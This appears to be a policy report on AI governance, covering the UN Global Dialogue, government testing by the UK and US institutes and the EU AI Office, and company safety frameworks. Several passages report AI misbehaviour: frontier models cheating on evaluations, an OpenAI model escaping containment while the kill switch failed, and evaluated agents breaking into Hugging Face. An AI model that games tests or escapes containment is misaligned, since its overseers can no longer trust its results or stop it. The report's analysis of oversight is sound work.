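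Under paragraphs 5 and 6, the Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside existing UN meetings. Each session has a multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation by the scientific panel and thematic discussions. Under paragraph 7, two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. They don't need anyone's approval for the summary, so they avoid a line-by-line negotiation, but this also means that no government has endorsed the result.

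Paragraph 8 changes the arrangement for the second Dialogue, in 2027. The co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, taking into account the earlier summaries and "contributions from other stakeholders". Companies, researchers and civil society can therefore contribute material, but governments will agree the text. The understandings will then feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue.

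### From 1,500 submissions to one summary

The Dialogue's first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, held regional, thematic and online consultations from January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Aneja and Gupta report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs asked participants how to structure the Dialogue and what it could add to existing initiatives.

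In the replies, governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which covers help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

Stakeholders also helped run the meeting, with one stakeholder representative and one member state chairing each thematic session together. Governments nominated senior officials and stakeholders nominated experts, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The chosen pairs helped design the sessions and guide the discussion. Stakeholders were better placed here than the groups in the EU code process, which had to win votes for a question before anyone would answer it. But the pairs had no say in the co-chairs' final summary.

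The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 people. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 UN member states sent delegations, more than 60 ministers came, and over 1,000 other organisations took part. On the first morning, governments had two hours for their high-level segment and stakeholders had one hour, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At three minutes per speaker, about 40 governments would have had time to speak, a quarter of those present, but only 20 stakeholder organisations, or 2%. Two thematic sessions ran at the same time that afternoon, so an organisation with one delegate had to miss one of them.

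The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to a meeting that attracted dozens of ministers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that she gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Aneja and Gupta wrote of the country's "absence", although it was not completely absent.

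In their summary, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development and has wide social and economic implications, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
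- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout AI's life cycle, and in particular protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene them all.

Capacity, the governments' first priority, is prominent in the first two points. Safety, the first priority of most other groups, has no point of its own, although protecting children is part of safety. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, so participants may have disagreed too much about frontier risks for the co-chairs to find any convergence. Even so, the effect of submissions that put safety first is hard to see in these points.

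Five civil society coalitions had made more specific requests. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, they asked the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also asked for the summary to list uses that require a ban or moratorium, such as mass biometric surveillance and systems that meaningfully add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of these requests is among the four points of convergence.

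The coalitions praised the co-chairs and called the first Dialogue an important start. They mainly complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. Their requests included help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for attendees who never get to speak.

The day after the Dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss what should follow, 70 of them from civil society and 19 from governments. Discussion groups there concluded that the UN had created platforms for exchange but had not shown how stakeholders' input shapes outcomes, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Without a new resolution, the co-chairs of the next Dialogue could explain how they used the input they received, as the working group behind California's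 frontier AI law did for some 60 submissions. Doing this for 1,500 submissions would take longer, but the co-chairs could group them by issue and give one answer per issue.

### When governments close the door

Across the three kinds of meeting, participation seems widest where the text is least binding, but three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the summits fit the pattern poorly. More than 1,000 organisations joined a UN meeting whose summary is not binding, while the only binding text came from a group that excluded them all. However, the Bletchley Declaration was no more binding than the New Delhi one, and the Bletchley summit had only a tiny fraction as many guests. The EU's code of practice also had about a thousand participants despite its legal weight, although thirteen experts drafted it.

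Changes within a single process are better evidence, because the subject and most of the participants stay the same. Civil society attended every meeting in Strasbourg while the committee was writing a study, but lost access to the drafting once states began to negotiate obligations. At the UN, stakeholders helped to chair discussions in 2026, but governments alone will agree the common understandings in 2027. Those understandings will not be legally binding, so legal force does not seem to be the whole explanation. Governments appear to exclude other participants when they start to negotiate what they will say in their own names, even if it is not legally enforceable.

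Headcounts can also mislead about who has access to leaders. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. They discussed regulation and AI infrastructure, according to Tanner and colleagues. One place at that lunch was probably more useful to a company than fifty at the Dialogue. Governments can take part in a large open forum and still meet privately with the companies they most want to hear from.

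### Talk without enforcement

Aneja and Gupta think the Dialogue is inherently limited because the UN can bring people together but has no authority to turn what they say into enforceable commitments. Researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva, so discussing them again adds little. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more debate from harms with ample evidence, and to use that evidence to develop mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. But member states, including those opposed, would have to give the UN the authority to make commitments enforceable.

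Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Computer Weekly in 2024 that the summits were one of the few places where the US and China met to discuss these issues. Several experts at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the UN Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in poorer countries to influence global AI governance. One compared the UN to an orchestra conductor because it coordinates existing institutions instead of creating new rules. Others found the Geneva meeting abstract and saw no clear next step.

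Whether talks can change behaviour without enforcement depends on what a government gains by breaking its word. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to penalise untested AI releases, each got 6 if both did so and 4 if neither did. If only one did, it got 2 and the other got 8. A joint declaration would be useless there, because a government that trusts the other to keep its promise gets 8 by breaking its own and only 6 by keeping it.

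Now suppose that a government that lets the other act alone loses 3 in trade and goodwill, and so gets 5 instead of 8. Each government then does best by matching the other. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will act, acting is worth 4 on average and not acting is worth 4.5, so it doesn't act. At 80%, acting is worth 5.2 and not acting 4.8. Acting becomes the better choice when the chance is above two-thirds. A meeting that raised both governments' confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore lead both to act, even without inspections or fines.

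Summits and dialogues are therefore most useful when governments want to cooperate but doubt that others will. They can do little when a government would rather race whatever its rivals do. They also work only if the right governments attend and are believed. The United States signed a declaration in New Delhi while the head of its delegation was rejecting global governance, so its signature probably did little to raise anyone's confidence.

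The UN will have a chance to improve on the first Dialogue at the second. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. In more than 500 submissions to the first Dialogue, contributors asked for the process to continue, but no session after New York is guaranteed. The General Assembly can decide whether to renew the Dialogue's mandate during the same review that will receive the governments' common understandings.

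## Government testing of AI models

Some governments test advanced AI models themselves, often before release. A test normally involves one developer, a government team and at most a few outside specialists, so this part of AI safety work has the fewest participants. Members of the public cannot apply to join a test of an unreleased model, although anyone could send the White House ideas for its AI Action Plan.

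The two best-known testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the standards agency NIST. Both rely on developers' consent, but the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to compel them to cooperate since August 2026.

### From agreement to release

A pre-release test begins with an agreement on access and confidentiality. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

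The developer gives evaluators access to the model, often in a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators need this version because a model with full safeguards may refuse a dangerous request without revealing whether it could carry it out. They also need the version customers will get, to test how well its safeguards work. NIST says that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across government may take part.

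The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards.

Evaluators report their findings privately to the developer, who can then fix weaknesses before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI working with companies in this way to strengthen their safeguards. Publication comes later, if at all. The AI Security Institute announced the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model and too late for readers to influence the release.

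The developer normally decides whether to release the model. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, AISI cannot stop the release. The developer may still listen, because ignoring a government warning would look reckless if an accident followed. Some companies have also promised in their safety frameworks to hold back models they cannot make safe enough.

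### What a test can establish

Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's own view that evaluations cannot currently provide confident assurance that a system is safe. They add that small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

If a developer gives evaluators only a few days to test a model, a finding of "no dangerous ability" may mean little, especially since an attacker could keep trying for months. For example, if a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, evaluators who make 100 independent attempts have a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 300 attempts, the chance drops to 5%.

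A bad result can also be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He considers failure on such a test more informative, because a model that cannot answer the questions is probably not dangerous in that respect. That inference holds only if the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

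Models can also distort their own test results by cheating. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that every frontier model it had tested for cheating on evaluations did cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute said that cheating does not always imply malicious intent, and that no cheating had yet escaped the manual review behind its published results. But it warned that both manual review and automated monitoring may fail to keep up with more capable models.

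### The British institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 to give ministers a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is a research organisation inside government, and no law gives it access to models. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, notes that it was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. When ministers changed the name, they said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus left groups that study bias with less reason to get involved.

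For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models. In December 2025, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across those tests.

A recent AI Security Institute study compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. This limits what pre-release testing of closed models can achieve. If evaluators find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, its developer can add safeguards, but an open model with a similar ability may be available to download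 about half a year later. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it.

AISI's most visible influence has been on ministers. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but was highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

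### Seventeen days without access

An institute that relies on developers' consent can lose access to models through no fault of its own. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

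The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the interruption lasted 17 days, and conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

The MPs' committee lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of a statutory power to get access. It also lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a deployment. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The two positions are compatible, because Parliament could give a separate regulator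 the power to demand access and stop a release, and leave AISI to run the tests.

Developers might still be more guarded with AISI if its findings could lead to a ban, but any testing that has consequences has this drawback. A British law would also not have fully solved the September problem. American companies would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from their own government, and they might have delayed the British launch to avoid choosing.

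### The American centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying at the time, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had no power to impose any. Lutnick also gave the centre the job of enhancing American innovation, so it now helps promote companies' models as well as checking them for dangers.

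Its leadership has been unstable. The administration removed Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in April 2026 and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Scientific panels also struggle to find experts without ties to developers.

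In June 2026 President Trump moved much of the responsibility for testing to the security agencies. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs them to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

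The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models behave in line with human values, towards security, such as protection from cyberattacks. A model good at hacking would get close attention under the order, but one good at manipulating people might not qualify.

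The public has learned little about how the US government's voluntary AI safety tests work. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials had settled the details but had not immediately explained what they would measure or how they would report results. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

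Officials had already told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the centre's public findings on Chinese models, which included significant security vulnerabilities. Evaluators can test an open-weight Chinese model without permission, and exposing its flaws helps its American competitors, so publishing flaws in American models would be a better sign of the centre's independence.

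Release decisions in the US are also less voluntary than the order suggests. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security in making Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models, according to SAN. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private releases. Developers that want the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse its requests.

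### Ways in for outsiders

Outsiders have more opportunities to develop tests than to take part in them. NIST formed the largest group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in February 2024, with more than 200 companies, universities, civil society organisations and public bodies. Members worked on guidelines for evaluating models' abilities, managing risks, labelling AI-generated content and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). They had no general right to examine unreleased models.

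In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". NIST's announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements mentions developers and government experts but not the consortium, so the consortium seems to have no role in those tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has since launched a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

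Specialist firms can get closer access to models by working as contractors. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for software that lets a model use tools during a test. Its testing software, Inspect, is free to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. A university team can therefore use Inspect to run its own tests on any model it can access, though usually only after the model is released.

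Grants bring more researchers into the work. In 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise a backer, although company money does not make the research unreliable.

Institutes also test models together. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, includes nine governments and the EU's AI Office. That would be too many for a confidential test, so the network has used its joint exercises mainly to improve testing methods. In 2025 Singapore's institute led testers from eight countries and the EU in an exercise on whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers chose two open-weight models and wrote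 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. They translated the prompts into ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. A language model and human reviewers then judged the models' answers to more than 6,000 translated prompts.

The testers found that the strength of safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the automated judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. A developer that tested its model only in English would miss both problems. The exercise also let countries without a frontier developer contribute, since Kenyan testers can judge an answer in Kiswahili better than Californian testers can. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British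 and American institutes had done.

### The AI Office's power to compel

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. The Commission can also evaluate a model if this information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model's interface or source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

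The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also impose fines for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
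|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets access | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | Consent or a legal demand |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | A fine |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, sometimes under White House pressure | The provider, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

As far as is known, the AI Office has used these powers only to request information, including from OpenAI and Anthropic about containment breaches. Such requests can reveal incidents a company would rather keep quiet, but the Office still has to rely on the company's account of its own model. An evaluation would let the Office check that account.

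The power to compel access has limits too. The Act does not require a provider to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office may begin its work after the model has reached users. The Office also needs enough skilled evaluators to use the access it can demand well. AISI has spent three years recruiting such evaluators, and a developer that trusts them may show them more than the law requires. But voluntary cooperation is least dependable when a developer has something to hide, and the threat of a fine gives that developer a reason to cooperate.

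People outside the AI Office can help it decide what to investigate. The office has opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and another channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. An engineer who knows that a company misreported a test could prompt an investigation without joining an official panel.

### Secrecy and ways to check it

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, and publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it invites attacks. Developers also have trade secrets and would share less with evaluators who might reveal them.

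Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether testing does any good. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and the developers release all of them. Perhaps none was dangerous, or perhaps five were, and the developers either fixed them after a private warning or ignored it. The public sees 20 releases in every case. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. This is evidence that the tests find real problems, but the number alone doesn't show how many the developers fixed or whether any launch was delayed.

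Institutes could publish a short summary of each evaluation without revealing dangerous methods. It could state which version the evaluators tested, how long they had, which risks they examined, and whether the developer changed the model or its release date as a result. Institutes would have to publish on a fixed schedule, without giving developers a veto. If developers could block unflattering summaries, readers would not know whether a missing summary meant a bad result or legal caution. Institutes could withhold details of a weakness until the developer had fixed it.

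When evidence has to stay secret, governments could let a few vetted researchers from universities and from civil society organisations with technical staff read the full reports. The researchers could then say publicly whether a summary was fair. This would be especially useful for risks that both the government and the developer have reasons to play down.

Independent reviewers could also check the government's tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the NSA could catch the agency's errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centres have secure facilities and do not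 depend on developers' money. However, because they rely on government contracts, they are better placed to correct a technical mistake than to challenge an agency that wants to suppress a finding.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more commercial route for Britain. AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms, and the national accreditation body would certify those that met them. This could add capacity faster than recruiting civil servants. But testing firms have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, so a public body would need to assign the work or repeat a sample of the tests. The reviewers would also need permission to publish their disagreement with an official result, even if they had to withhold the technical reasons.

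## Safety practice led by companies and its tension with public rules

Government evaluators have access to a few models for a limited time. For the rest of a model's development, a company mostly follows safety rules it wrote itself. Developers publish these rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks, and since 2025 the EU and California have built public rules around them.

### How a framework works

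According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer's safety framework usually names in advance the capabilities that would make a model intolerably dangerous without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It also sets out how and when the developer will test for these capabilities, and how the results will affect its decisions to develop or release a model.

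One test that the Forum describes measures how much a model helps novices. Suppose a developer asks 200 novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, half of them with access to the model. Ten of the 100 without the model succeed, and so do 25 of the 100 with it, an increase of 15 percentage points. If its threshold is 20 points, the developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards. But with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points, so it may be above the threshold. Under a company framework, the developer sets the threshold, can revise it, and decides whether to run a bigger test, add safeguards or go ahead with the release.

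In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests, judged the results and then chose the stronger safeguards itself. Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI deserves some credit for candour, because a company that wanted to avoid attention could have tested less thoroughly. But its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree before the release.

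### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Sixteen companies made this practice an international commitment when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to define the risks it considered intolerable and to publish a framework for managing them before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Governments hosted the summit, but each company set its own thresholds, and the commitments did not specify an inspector or any penalties.

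Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop common safety methods, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its head, Chris Meserole, defended the frameworks at a panel in July 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). He argued that some AI risks could appear suddenly and at extreme scale, so companies would act too late if they waited for evidence of harm. He saw growing agreement that biological risks, advanced cyberattacks and AI that does its own research and development need a new kind of risk management. He also said companies were still experimenting with what a framework should look like.

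The Forum helps most with shared testing methods. If six developers use the same test for biological risks, for example, outsiders can compare their results. But its members are all companies, and it has no legal power to make them run a test or act on the results.

### How far companies have kept their promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

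Other promises have fared worse. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%. The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so some companies with low scores may have good security that they did not disclose. Failing to disclose it is still a shortcoming when the public has to rely on companies' promises.

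A promise to stop at a threshold also depends on tests that can detect when a model has reached it. Open Philanthropy, a funder that invited researchers to develop better tests, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to do what companies and governments expected of them. If the tests fail to detect that a model has reached the threshold, a company could keep its promise as written and still release the model.

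Some company promises are too vague for anyone to judge whether they have been broken. A forum post on Anthropic's 2024 model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, says that chief executive Dario Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Others had the same impression, but according to the post, Anthropic never made a firm public commitment. Critics could therefore complain when the company launched a leading model, but they had no broken rule to cite.

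In November 2026, the World Internet Conference called for countries to coordinate verification so that people can check and compare safety commitments and track them over time. Researchers doing this work currently have to start from whatever each company chooses to publish.

### The case for company leadership and the case against

The best argument for company-led practice is that much of the danger now arises before release, when only the developer is present. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were unreleased models under evaluation. A government that starts work only when a product reaches the market would have missed the episode. Developers can see a problem during a training run, understand it better than anyone else and stop the run the same day. They can also try a new safeguard on one model and drop it if it fails.

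However, a developer that judges its own model has a large financial stake in the result. Its staff may be honest and still give the benefit of the doubt to a product the company needs to sell. Competition adds to the pressure, as in the two-developer example. A company can also rewrite its framework when following it becomes expensive, which is when people outside the company most need it to stay in place.

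These arguments are compatible because companies can be the right organizations to run the safeguards without being the right ones to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The events of 2026 gave some evidence on both points.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

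The new safety monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's use of computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). At that rate, a company with 120 units of computing power could use only 100 for training if it monitored that training, while a competitor without monitoring could use all 120. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said it saw no need to pause. It may have been right about its own models, but outsiders didn't have enough information to tell whether Anthropic was safer or just less worried. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui noted that they might be hard to persuade.

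On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI admits that AI companies cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

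OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the rules the company had adopted by 18 November. Under these rules, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and the strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release.

The September pause is good evidence that companies can act faster than public bodies. OpenAI stopped at once, at what it later called "a real competitive cost", and restarted eight days before the EU's scientific panel held its special meeting on such incidents. OpenAI also changed its rules within two months.

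But the escape came a month after the August pause, when OpenAI had already promised to secure its research environments. The company then decided for itself that it was safe to restart. A nuclear operator also writes its own safety case, but a regulator can reject it. OpenAI's new review has no equivalent step, so a reader has to trust that the reviewers would reject a launch the rest of the company wanted.

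### Three dismissals and four assessors

News broke in early October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

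Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

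Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the material. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the punishment. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and those employees now have a reason to say less.

The case also made Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" more important. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

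Researchers told NPR that this fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that each assessor had a narrow remit, that only two seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

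The access may still be better than what most outsiders had before, and OpenAI says it covers some of its most sensitive tools and models. Anthropic has made a broader promise in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. NPR reports that a recent assessment by METR, an outside evaluator, of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development led some people to call for new regulation. In each case the company grants access by agreement, so it can also narrow that access.

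### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under their proposal, a company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to keep building AI without giving up human control. They want the rules to be shared because a careful company would otherwise fall behind its competitors.

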